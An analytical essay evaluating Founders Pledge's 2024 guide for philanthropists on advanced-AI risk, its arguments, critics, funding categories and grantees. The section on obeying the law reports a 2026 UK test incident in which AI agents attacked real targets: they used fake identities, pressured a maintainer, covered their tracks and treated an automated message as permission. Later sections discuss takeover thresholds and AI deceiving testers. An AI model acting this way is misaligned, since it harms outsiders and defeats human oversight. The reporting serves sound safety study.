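# The Founders Pledge guide for philanthropists on risks from advanced AI

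## What the guide is and whether its case for giving holds

Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, published *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Philanthropists* in 2024. The researcher Tom Barnes wrote the guide for donors deciding whether to fund work on the dangers of AI, and which work to fund. He argues that AI companies and governments are neglecting those dangers and that private donors have to step in.

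The guide comes in three lengths. The shortest is the launch summary, *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, and the others are a condensed report and a 140-page technical report. Founders Pledge launched the guide on 20 June 2024, according to its *Research database*. It had covered the subject before, in a 2019 report on safeguarding the future and later reports on military AI, but this was its first full guide to AI for donors.

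### Founders Pledge and its author

Founders Pledge, based in London, asks technology entrepreneurs to pledge a chosen percentage of what they earn when they sell their companies, and then helps them decide where to give it. Its members had pledged over $10 billion and donated more than $950 million by June 2024, as Barnes reported in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), his announcement of the guide on an online forum. Part of the gap exists because members owe nothing until they sell. Members also don't have to follow the advice. In 2023 they gave $30.3 million to charities working on global risks, including $9.2 million to charities that Founders Pledge recommends, according to its *Global catastrophic risks*.

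Members and other donors pay for the organization's work. One past funder is Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that counts advanced AI among its focus areas. It recommended $5,222,653 for Founders Pledge over three years in *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)*. With an earlier grant of $1,032,947 and another of $1,500,000 in 2020, the total is about $7.8 million. The money was for general support and was not tied to any particular conclusion about AI. Still, when the two organizations agree, a donor is not getting two wholly independent opinions.

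Barnes joined Founders Pledge in September 2021, after a degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Warwick and an internship at the research group Rethink Priorities. In 2024 he worked on secondment to the UK government as an AI policy expert. His main conclusion, according to Founders Pledge, was that governments are unprepared for dangers that advanced AI will pose "very soon".

The guide also takes its method from Founders Pledge's *Our methodology*, which gives three tests for choosing a problem. They are scale (often called importance), meaning how big the problem is or how many lives it affects; neglectedness, or how well funded it already is; and tractability, or whether there are proven or plausible ways to solve it. A problem has to do reasonably well on all three, because money is poorly spent on a danger that no grant could reduce, however large, or on a solvable one that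 others have already paid to solve.

### The argument, step by step

Barnes gives six key points. Five of them form a chain:

1. General, highly capable AI will probably arrive within a couple of decades, and might arrive within a few years.
2. Such systems could do many kinds of harm, up to catastrophe.
3. The companies building them are racing, with too little caution.
4. Governments lack the resources and skill to restrain the companies, and are vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which an industry ends up steering its own regulator.
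5. Donors must therefore act where companies and governments fall short.

The sixth point lists four kinds of work to fund: global resilience, government capacity, coordination between major players, and technical safety research. Barnes published recommendations for four organizations and a pooled fund alongside the guide.

The step about timing requires only a fair chance that powerful systems will come soon enough for a grant made now to affect how they turn out. Fortune (2025) reported no consensus on when or whether superintelligence would arrive, with aggressive estimates in the late 2020s and conservative ones much later. But superintelligence there means AI that outperforms all of humanity at most cognitive tasks, and Barnes has a less demanding standard in mind. When a reader asked what he meant by "advanced AI", he replied that he was "somewhat loose with definitions" and used it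 in effect like "transformative AI", the usual term for AI that changes the economy on the scale of a historic transformation. Rejecting this step would require confidence that no such AI will arrive for many decades.

To explain the worst outcome, in which humans permanently lose control, the full report uses a term from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). "APS systems" are advanced, able to plan and strategically aware. Carlsmith argues that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but look good enough to deploy. He then argues that some deployed systems will seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage, and that some of this power-seeking will grow in scale. Each claim assumes the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Five such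 steps at 80 percent each give about a one in three chance. That is still enough to justify giving when the loss is this large, and lesser catastrophes do not require every step.

The racing step has to show that companies have a lasting reason to take more risk than the public would accept. If they were merely careless, showing them the evidence would make them stop. The government step then has to show that governments won't solve the problem instead. Barnes's secondment is first-hand evidence for this, though from one observer in one country.

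The key points offer the least support for the last step. Failures by companies and governments show that a gap exists, but not that a donor's money can close it. They also don't establish how neglected the problem is, because other philanthropists, whom the five points leave out, may already be filling the gap. On the three tests, the chain of argument makes a strong claim about scale and a partial claim about neglectedness. Tractability depends on the particular work a donor can fund.

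### Whether companies gain by taking risks

Four days after the launch, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett posted three comments under Barnes's announcement, each disputing a passage from the condensed or the full report. Barnes answers none of them in the archived thread, where his only reply is the one about definitions. The comments still deserve an answer because they dispute the steps on which the guide's argument most depends.

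Barnett first disputed the claim that big technology companies have an incentive to act irresponsibly. The condensed report bases this claim on negative externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. In its account, AI companies collect the profits while society bears the harm, as when a chemical company pollutes a river, and competition makes the problem worse because it leaves even a well-meaning company with less to spend on safety. Barnett objected that extinction would kill the developers too, so a fully rational and informed company might have no reason to race. He thought the main problem was ignorance, because nobody can easily predict what AI will do once it is widespread.

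He is right that the directors of a chemical company can live upstream of its pollution, while nobody can escape extinction. But a company's owners and staff would still bear only a small share of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that cutting corners adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, and that a company worth $1 trillion has 5,000 staff who each value their own life at $10 million. Together they stand to lose $1.05 trillion, so the added risk costs them $10.5 billion. Counting all eight billion people at the same rate raises the cost to $800 trillion. A prize between those two amounts would be worth the risk to the company but not to humanity as a whole. Altruism narrows the gap, since founders have children and most people do not want strangers to die, but it would take a lot of altruism to close a gap of about 76,000 to one.

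Competition further weakens a company's incentive to hold back. If a rival will build the same system anyway, a company that slows down gives up the gains and removes only part of the danger. Barnett's reply also does not apply to harms short of extinction. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that organizations building AI have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards against harms such as manipulated information and destabilized political institutions, because these harms are diffuse and the organizations do not bear them.

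Ignorance is surely part of the problem too, and the two explanations reinforce each other, since a company has little reason to pay for knowledge that mostly protects other people. Later events fit the incentive explanation a little better, because companies that had written safety pledges had at least acknowledged the dangers in writing. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covered an assessment by an institute that has long advocated action on catastrophic AI risk. The retreat does not prove that competition caused it, and the assessors' panel included prominent critics of the industry.

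Barnett saw that the distinction matters to donors, because externalities call for a tax or regulation, while ignorance calls for research into how AI is likely to unfold. His objection is therefore a stronger argument for changing what a donor funds than for funding nothing. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World* (2024), Barnes discussed whether the "classic story" of racing is true.

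### Whether an AI with other goals would obey the law

The full report lists ways a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might take power: hacking, manipulating people, gaining social influence, siphoning off money, and developing dangerous technology. Barnett replied that the list leaves out the ordinary ways of getting what one wants. People don't share each other's goals, which is why criminal law exists, yet they mostly get things like houses and food by trading for them. He saw no reason for AIs to be different, and he expected legal institutions to get better at policing clever agents as AIs joined those institutions.

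The best answer is that law works on agents it can catch and punish. Trade is rational as long as an agent gains more from it than from taking, which depends on the odds of getting caught, the penalty, and the other side's strength. An AI that can copy itself or change its identity may face none of these in the usual form. The dispute therefore depends on whether enforcement keeps up with AI capability, which both sides had to argue by analogy in 2024.

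The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, runs cybersecurity tests in which an AI agent must find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff had run one challenge 122 times with seven models, and that in ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions staff counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

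In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no real-world harm.

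Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It lied to strangers because it found that this was one way to finish its task. That is hard to reconcile with Barnett's expectation that lawful means would usually win out, but it fits the reply about enforcement, since the agent faced no penalty that mattered to it and could take on a new identity without losing anything.

The conditions were unusual, though. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. It may also have believed that the people were part of the exercise, which is the most serious excuse because deceiving a simulated maintainer breaks no law.

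Later work weakened the excuse but did not remove it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) treats the episode as partly a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably respect the limits it had been given. For the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

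A clearer prohibition helps only partly. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAI model in a fully simulated setting. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the model attacked outside targets less often but did not stop. It often asked for permission and then treated an automated message as approval.

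None of this is evidence that the agents had long-term goals. They worked to solve the challenge the testers had set, and even their cooperation with each other served that challenge. Barnett wrote in a footnote that he did not expect GPT-5 or GPT-6 to spontaneously develop a desire for resources or self-preservation, and these tests do not contradict him. They do show that an AI can use fraud to pursue a limited goal that people gave it. That supports the guide's claim of serious risk, but the further step to permanent disempowerment remains about as well supported as Carlsmith's argument had left it.

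### One try or many

Barnett's remaining comment disputed the full report's claim that people must both specify the right goal for a powerful AI and get the AI to adopt it "on the first try". He thought this was wrong on any reading of "first try". The first general AI systems are weak and capabilities grow in increments, he wrote, so developers will have many attempts at alignment before any system could overpower humanity. If the phrase refers to the last system built before a takeover, he argued, that is a last try, informed by everything learned earlier. If it means only that no one can undo the spread of AI, the same is true of electricity.

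He is right that there are many tries, but good behavior in the early ones may be weak evidence about the first one that could go irreversibly wrong. An AI that can't yet disempower humanity risks being shut down if it misbehaves, so even one with bad goals has a reason to behave well if it understands its position. That reason disappears once the AI is capable enough to disempower humanity.

The 2026 incidents are the kind of tries Barnett had in mind. Models failed visibly, people caught them, and the testers changed their methods. Anthropic also reviewed its own records, and on 30 July it described three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth that the first search had missed. In all four, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access,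 but a configuration error had connected it. A scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to attack anything real.

It is less clear whether the lessons apply to later models. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra attempted complete attacks in simulation more often than two earlier OpenAI models. They thought the model's awareness of being in a simulation may have caused some of this behavior, but they remained concerned.

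Learning from failures also requires someone whose job is to notice them, which bears on Barnes's claim that governments are ill-equipped. UK AISI, which is part of the British government, found the incident itself and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But it had left internet access on, a habit from testing weaker models, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran, and a wary maintainer stopped the malicious code. Two years after the guide, "ill-equipped" is too harsh for this institute, but its safeguards had still not kept up with the models it was testing, even though it has more expertise in them than most governments can call on.

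## Choosing what kind of work to fund

Even if AI risk calls for action, a donor needs to know what the money would buy. Founders Pledge did not rank the guide's four kinds of work in its launch summary. It later published a separate case for global resilience, probably the least familiar of the four.

### Global resilience

Much of the money spent on AI risk goes toward preventing the release of dangerous systems. Resilience work prepares for the times when this fails. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* compares it to fire safety, where a building's owner tries to prevent fires but also installs smoke alarms, keeps extinguishers within reach and plans an evacuation. Specialists in nuclear safety and information security use the term "defense in depth" for this approach of having several layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not cause disaster.

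For AI, Founders Pledge describes three layers:

- **Prevention** lowers the chance of a local catastrophe, which here means that someone deploys a dangerous AI system.
- **Response** lowers the chance that the catastrophe becomes global because the system gains widespread power.
- **Resilience** lowers the chance that a global catastrophe becomes existential, meaning that it threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

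Resilience measures are supposed to raise the "takeover threshold", the level of capability at which an AI system could disempower humanity. That level depends on the world as well as on the AI. A system that relies on blackmail, for instance, needs more skill where officials have practiced reporting it. Founders Pledge proposes seven measures:

1. Build ways to disconnect or deactivate a dangerous system quickly.
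2. Train key people and institutions to resist bribery, blackmail and manipulation.
3. Write clear plans for containing a system that seems capable of takeover.
4. Fix weaknesses in defenses against pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that a hostile AI might exploit.
5. Keep advanced AI out of nuclear weapons control and critical infrastructure.
6. Give even a misaligned AI a reason to cooperate, perhaps by guaranteeing it some resources.
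7. Improve society's general preparedness for disasters.

The list of resilience measures does not fit the definition of resilience. Shutdown and containment stop a system before it gains widespread power, so they belong to response. Elsewhere in the post, Founders Pledge describes resilience as starting as soon as a dangerous system is deployed, which would also cover the response layer. Guaranteeing an AI some resources gives it less reason to take over but does not raise the threshold for doing so. A donor who gives to "resilience" could therefore be funding anything from shutdown mechanisms to anti-bribery training, and should ask which work the money would support.

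While AI keeps improving, a higher threshold also only delays the danger. If capability could be measured on one scale and doubled every year, doubling the threshold would delay it by a year. That year is most useful if someone uses it to make the AI systems themselves safer.

### What one resilience grant bought

Founders Pledge granted $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan US think tank, to study how the US government could detect and respond to dangerous AI. The money came from Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, a pooled fund open to any donor. *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response*, published by Founders Pledge, lists ideas for CNAS to explore, such as stronger protection for whistleblowers, a safety review board to learn from early "warning shots", and crisis plans adapted to AI. Founders Pledge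 chose CNAS partly for its access to power, as several former staff members have taken senior national security posts.

The grant very probably paid for *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers 2025), which covers the same subjects and acknowledges Founders Pledge's support. The report recommends that Congress protect AI whistleblowers and that officials write contingency plans before a crisis. It also recommends that government, companies and nonprofits rehearse incidents together and review real ones afterward. Agencies would first need to agree on what an "AI incident" is. The report's proposed definition distinguishes attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and AI failures or misuse that endanger critical infrastructure or national security.

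Most of this work counts as prevention or response under Founders Pledge's own definitions. Whistleblowers can expose a dangerous system before its release, and rehearsals can limit the damage afterward, but little in the report would help humanity recover from a global catastrophe.

The funder also did not control the conclusions. Egan and colleagues call the EU a cautionary tale of regulation that hampers innovation, while Founders Pledge later praised the EU as furthest ahead in acting on frontier AI. CNAS keeps sole editorial control, which probably makes its advice more credible in Washington.

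Such a grant would most obviously fail if nobody acted on the report. Founders Pledge concedes that officials may not adopt every recommendation right away, but hopes the work will at least advance the discussion. At this price, a small chance of success could justify the grant, but it is hard to tell whether a grant has a small chance or none.

### What a cut in each layer is worth

A simple calculation helps in comparing the layers. The figures are illustrative. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that someone deploys a dangerous system, a 30 percent chance that the resulting catastrophe then becomes global, and a 50 percent chance that a global catastrophe then becomes existential:

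0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.03

The existential risk is 3 percent. Cutting any one of the three figures by a fifth lowers it to 2.4 percent, so a donor who cares only about existential catastrophe should fund whichever cut costs least. If the cut costs $500 million through prevention and $50 million through resilience, resilience is ten times as cost-effective.

Donors who also want to prevent catastrophes that aren't existential have reason to favor prevention and response over resilience. The chance of any global catastrophe is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 percent. Lowering either number by a fifth, through better prevention or response, reduces that chance to 4.8 percent, while better resilience leaves it at 6 percent. Resilience could also lead companies and governments to take more risks. If it lowers the chance that a global catastrophe becomes existential from 0.50 to 0.40, but raises the chance of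 a dangerous deployment from 0.20 to 0.25, the existential risk remains 3 percent.

The bigger problem is that a system that can defeat one layer may also be able to defeat the next. An AI that deceives its developer's testers could also deceive the officials meant to contain it. The table, which again uses invented figures, keeps the same averages but divides dangerous systems into weak and highly capable ones.

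| | Weak systems | Capable systems | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of deployment | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 in total |
| Chance that the catastrophe becomes global | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 on average |
| Chance that it then becomes existential | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 on average |
| Existential risk | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.042 in total |

Capable systems are only a quarter of the dangerous deployments, but they cause three quarters of the global catastrophes. The average of 0.50 is therefore too low for the deployments that cause a global catastrophe, and the right figure is 0.70. This correction raises the estimated risk from 3 percent to 4.2 percent.

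The mistake matters most when a donor judges a project. Suppose a resilience program halves the existential figure for weak systems, from 0.40 to 0.20, and does nothing against capable ones. The program cuts the risk by about 7 percent, from 4.2 to 3.9 percent, but multiplying the averages would suggest a cut of 30 percent, from 3 to 2.1 percent. A donor should therefore ask whether a project would still work against a system that had already fooled its developer. A physical power switch that no software can override might still work, but a plan that relies on officials noticing something odd in their email probably would not.

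The UK AISI incident offers some evidence on both sides. The open-source maintainer was a later layer of defence that worked after the test environment had failed, but a more persuasive agent might have got past the maintainer too.

### Whether resilience is neglected and easier than prevention

Founders Pledge gives four reasons for funding resilience. Resilience adds a layer of defense that can still help after prevention fails; it protects against many threats at once, including pandemics and nuclear war; philanthropists have given it relatively little attention; and it is likely to be easier to make progress on than prevention.

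The value of an extra layer depends on how independent it is of the others, as the table shows. The claims about breadth and neglect are also in tension, because the more dangers a measure covers, the more likely someone already funds it. For example, health ministries prepare for pandemics regardless of their views on AI.

The claim of neglect is much weaker now that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has taken up the subject. In 2026 the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. That is over 800 times the CNAS grant. The foundation also expects to spend $25 billion in the years ahead on resilience and life sciences combined.

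These plans depend heavily on the value of one company, OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of the foundation's stake at the end of 2025, a year in which it made only about $41 million in grants. But the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the foundation has approved $1 billion in commitments across its programs in eight months and paid out hundreds of millions.

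Zaremba uses "resilience" more broadly than Founders Pledge does. The program's four initial areas are engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Under Founders Pledge's scheme, making models safe counts as prevention, and the effects on young people don't fit any of its categories. The program and the scheme overlap in biosecurity and cybersecurity, where OpenAI is also active. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to a biology model for vetted developers and US government partners.

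A donor should no longer assume that those two fields are short of money. Small grants probably achieve more in containment plans, training against blackmail and ways to bargain with a misaligned AI, since Zaremba mentions none of them. An independent donor is also better placed than a foundation that holds a lot of OpenAI shares to fund research on forcing AI companies to disclose more.

Founders Pledge argues that resilience is easier than prevention for two reasons. It expects competition to make prevention steadily harder, which fits the companies' retreat from their safety pledges. It also says that full prevention requires deep technical knowledge of AI, while resilience can build on existing crisis management. Disaster drills can build on that experience, but nobody has long experience of shutting down software that can copy itself, or of bargaining with it. Egan and colleagues also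 conclude that government work on AI risk needs deep technical expertise to be effective. Some of the seven measures are therefore easier than prevention, but those aimed most directly at AI may be harder.

### Government capacity

Companies know far more about their AI systems than the officials who are supposed to oversee them. Grants to improve government capacity pay for policy research, technical advice and tests that regulators can use. These grants reduce risk if they help officials spot a dangerous system earlier or make a company fix it.

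Two events in 2026 tested Barnes's low view of governments and Founders Pledge's 2024 complaint that governments had failed to act decisively. On 2 August the EU AI Office became the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over frontier AI, as Founders Pledge had anticipated in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on providers of general-purpose models. In the US, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June directing the government to evaluate the cyber capabilities of frontier models before release. Developers are to give agencies up to 30 days of early access.

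The order changes a US system that relied on voluntary cooperation when Egan and colleagues described it in November 2025. One developer had reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation. The order does not fully solve that problem, since its testing mandate is for cyber capabilities. A later president could also revoke it.

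Barnes's point that governments lack resources has held up better. The US government's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10–20 million in fiscal year 2025, according to Egan and colleagues, who propose $59.2 million a year. Four technology companies were expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025, at least 16,000 times CAISI's budget. Other governments spend more. The UK institute was due to receive $88 million for fiscal year 2026, and the EU office started with $54.2 million and employed more than 100 experts by late 2025. Even so, Founders Pledge wrote in 2026 that all three bodies need outside expertise just to fulfill their basic mandates. The research organization GovAI also describes expertise and staffing in government as "uncomfortably scarce".

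Barnes also feared regulatory capture. It is harder to measure, but voluntary testing makes it more likely, because an agency that needs a company's permission to examine a model has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. The EU's new powers reduce that dependence, provided the office has the staff to use them.

For a donor, the most useful work has therefore shifted from persuading governments to act to helping them use the powers they have. But if philanthropists keep paying for a regulator's tests, legislators have less reason to fund them, and the expertise stays outside government. Politicians can also undo the work, and Founders Pledge believes support for the UK institute has weakened. A government that understands AI better may use that knowledge to compete harder. Egan and colleagues, for example, want officials to see new capabilities early partly so that the military can adopt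 them quickly.

### Coordination among the major players

A company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. Coordination grants are meant to make it safer for rivals to show restraint together, and they mostly pay for meetings, draft agreements and research on how to check compliance.

One common form is Track II dialogue, unofficial talks between experts and former officials of rival states. Founders Pledge has supported such talks on nuclear weapons, including $200,000 in 2023 for US–China talks run by the Pacific Forum. It had earlier funded CNAS to work on an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement". Rules of that kind could keep an accident involving military AI from looking like a deliberate attack. Unofficial talks can explore ideas that governments are not ready to propose, but the participants can't make binding commitments, and years of meetings may produce no agreement.

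Rivals give up less by sharing warnings than by accepting limits. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* describes an OpenAI grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, for an international system to flag biological threats from AI. The nonprofit's application was one of 14 winners out of more than 400.

Limits on AI development do little if the parties can't tell whether others are cheating. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* therefore calls for faster work on verification technology, so that parties who distrust each other can still make agreements. In the full report, the think tank IFP proposes that CAISI and industry lead a consortium to develop the technology, coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center and launch prize competitions funded by philanthropists. A prize suits a donor who can recognize a working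 device but can't judge which team will build one. It helps small teams less if they need money before they start.

The same plan would extend the US lead over China to gain time and bargaining power, which could undermine coordination. A large lead may persuade China to negotiate, or it may convince Chinese leaders that any agreement would keep them in second place and that they should compete harder. Donors who fund this work are betting on the first outcome, or at least preparing in case both governments come to want a deal.

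### Technical safety research

Developers can't yet reliably make an AI system pursue the goals they intend, or confirm that it does. Grants for technical research pay for researchers, computing power and independent tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Can Defense in Depth Work for AI*, an interview with Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, covers training models to be less deceptive, understanding their inner workings, and supervising systems whose output people struggle to check.

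A small team can change a widely used product. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when someone made it directly. Founders Pledge, which funds FAR.AI, reports that after FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is evidence that prevention is not too difficult for donors. But this fault was visible in testing, and a system that behaves well only when tested would be much harder to correct.

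Outside money also has to add something to what companies already spend. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly support an AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund has over $10 million and chose one group of projects from more than 100 proposals. There is demand for grants, then, though we can't judge the quality of the proposals from their number. An independent donor can fund research that companies have little reason to pay for, especially tests that might embarrass them. That research only helps if companies act on the results, and a method that makes models more reliable may also make them more profitable and speed up the AI race.

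The table of weak and capable systems favors technical research over most resilience work. If most of the danger comes from systems that can defeat one layer of defense after another, adding layers helps less than making sure those systems don't try to defeat them.

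## Choosing recipients and tracing the grants

A donor who has chosen a kind of work to support still has to decide whom to fund. Founders Pledge recommended four organizations alongside the guide, as well as its own Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund). Donors who follow these recommendations rely on Founders Pledge's judgment of people and projects as well as its argument about AI.

### How Founders Pledge vets an organization

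The search starts from a problem and the most promising ways to tackle it. Researchers then draw up a long list of organizations doing that work, using internet searches and suggestions from experts and like-minded donors. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to charity* gives six criteria for judging them:

1. Track record
2. Strength of the team
3. Room for more funding, or how much more money the organization could use well
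4. Quality of the projects it has planned
5. Evidence of cost-effectiveness
6. Any warning signs found in due diligence, such as a lack of transparency

Usually three to ten organizations score well on all six. Researchers examine these in more depth and spend around 20 days on each one they end up recommending.

Even 20 days may not be enough to find out what a think tank has achieved. A malaria charity can count the nets it has handed out, but a new policy usually has many backers, so researchers have to ask the people involved who did what. Most advocacy also makes a change happen sooner instead of creating one that would never have happened, and a later government may repeal the change. Founders Pledge therefore treats past policy successes mainly as a sign of general competence and pays particular attention to how an organization chooses its projects.

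The Founders Pledge guide compares this kind of giving to venture capital, where a few big wins make up for many failures. But unlike an investor, who eventually learns which companies succeeded, a donor trying to prevent a rare catastrophe may never find out which grants helped.

### The four organizations

Founders Pledge described its recommendations as "covering our four respective focus areas" but did not say which organization went with which area. If the two lists are in the same order, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience goes with global resilience, the Institute for Law and AI with government capacity, the Effective Institutions Project with coordination, and FAR.AI with technical safety research. Only the last pairing is obvious, since the other three organizations all try to influence governments.

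The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a British think tank that advises officials on extreme risks from AI and biology, and on how government manages risk in general. Founders Pledge recommends it because British policy can spread abroad and because officials have taken its advice before. Founders Pledge's profile *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* gives examples including the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy and a change to the national security risk assessment, which now looks five years ahead instead of two. New funding was meant to help CLTR grow from nine staff to fifteen by 2025. The profile is out of date and still describes the autumn 2023 AI safety summit as a future event. By May 2024, CLTR's *Our Team* page listed eleven people.

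CLTR also has a large backer in Open Philanthropy, which recommended £4 million over three years and offered to match other donations one for one, up to another £3 million. Donors may want to ask whether any of the matching money is left. If so, each pound they give brings CLTR a second pound, although Open Philanthropy might otherwise have given that pound to another safety group.

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) studies how law can govern AI, advises legislators and trains lawyers for the field. Founders Pledge's profile *Institute for Law and AI (LawAI)* recommends it mainly because lawmakers need help writing AI rules that are clear and can survive a court challenge. New funding was meant to pay for operations staff, research, policy advice and training.

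LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025 and grew from 20 to 28 staff, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It expects to grow by half in each of the next two years, which would bring it to 63 people. If spending rises at the same rate, its costs would reach about $11.5 million a year, so it probably has room for more funding. Its director advised the EU AI Office on the safety chapter of a code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Two of its former research scholars joined the office in 2025.

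Some of LawAI's research concerns Barnett's question of whether a misaligned AI would obey the law. Its researchers propose that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions. One of its fellows, the economist Henry Thompson, built a simple model in which budgets and government sanctions lead misaligned agents to behave normally.

The Effective Institutions Project (EIP) tries to influence the companies, governments and international bodies that will shape AI. It brings together groups that rarely cooperate, commissions reports on institutions such as the US National Security Council, and advises donors, for whom it has written its own guide. In its profile *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, Founders Pledge recommends EIP partly because it has ties to a wide range of funders. Founders Pledge knew of no other group trying both to engage large mainstream donors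 and to get the field's separate camps talking to each other. New funding would pay for more staff so that EIP could work on more institutions.

The known grants to EIP are small. Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 over two years for its AI governance work. The Packard Foundation's *Effective Institutions Project Inc* lists $150,000 in 2024 for a project on American governance and the same amount in 2025 for general support. An extra $100,000 would probably achieve more at EIP than at the larger organizations, but its effects would be the hardest to check. EIP once helped run a workshop for funders who planned to give away hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024. If they had $200 million between them, the workshop would have been worth $200,000 if it made that money 0.1 percent more effective, but an outsider can't tell whether it did.

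FAR.AI's technical research aims to make AI systems robust (hard to break or trick) and to improve how developers test and align them. Its researchers found weaknesses in Go programs that play better than any human. In its profile *FAR AI*, Founders Pledge recommends the organization partly for its influence on research at major labs and its dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists, which also count as coordination. New funding was meant to expand the research and the workshops.

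FAR.AI now has far more money than a small donor could provide. It secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main backers include Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies help fund. A gift of $100,000 would add about a third of one percent to those commitments. Such a gift could still matter if it paid for something the larger funders won't support, so a donor should ask what FAR.AI can't do with the money it already has.

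### The missing cost-effectiveness estimates

None of the four profiles includes a cost-effectiveness estimate. Founders Pledge writes that it tries to model the marginal impact of organizations "in all cases", if only roughly, so estimates may well exist. A donor should ask to see them and which assumptions affect them most.

Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose a $500,000 campaign has a 10 percent chance of bringing a safety law forward by two years. While in force, the law lowers the yearly risk of a catastrophe that would kill ten million people by 0.01 percentage points. The expected benefit is:

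0.10 × 2 × 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 200 lives

That is $2,500 per life, slightly better than the roughly $3,000 that Founders Pledge quotes for top malaria charities. But if the law would have passed only six months later without the campaign, the cost rises to $10,000 per life. Nobody can observe how long the law would have taken, and a small change in that guess can determine whether the grant looks better or worse than malaria nets.

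A donor who can't get a model can still ask who else would fund the work and what the organization would drop if nobody funded it.

### One organization or the fund

Donors who give to the GCR Fund leave these judgments to Founders Pledge. According to the *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* page on the donation site Every.org, Founders Pledge staff review grants about once a quarter, or sooner in urgent cases, and take nothing from donations for overhead. The fund can also support projects that are too new or too small for most donors to hear about. The stated aim in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* is to fill gaps where the largest funders are too slow, too politically constrained or too closely tied to particular groups.

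The donor gives up control over what the money supports and when it is granted. The fund also covers nuclear war, pandemics and conflict between great powers, and in 2025 about 59% of the money it granted went to projects with a stated AI component. Donors gave the fund $8,252,884 that year, but it granted $1,676,315, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. On 3 December 2025 it held $7,463,410, enough for almost four and a half years of grants at the same pace.

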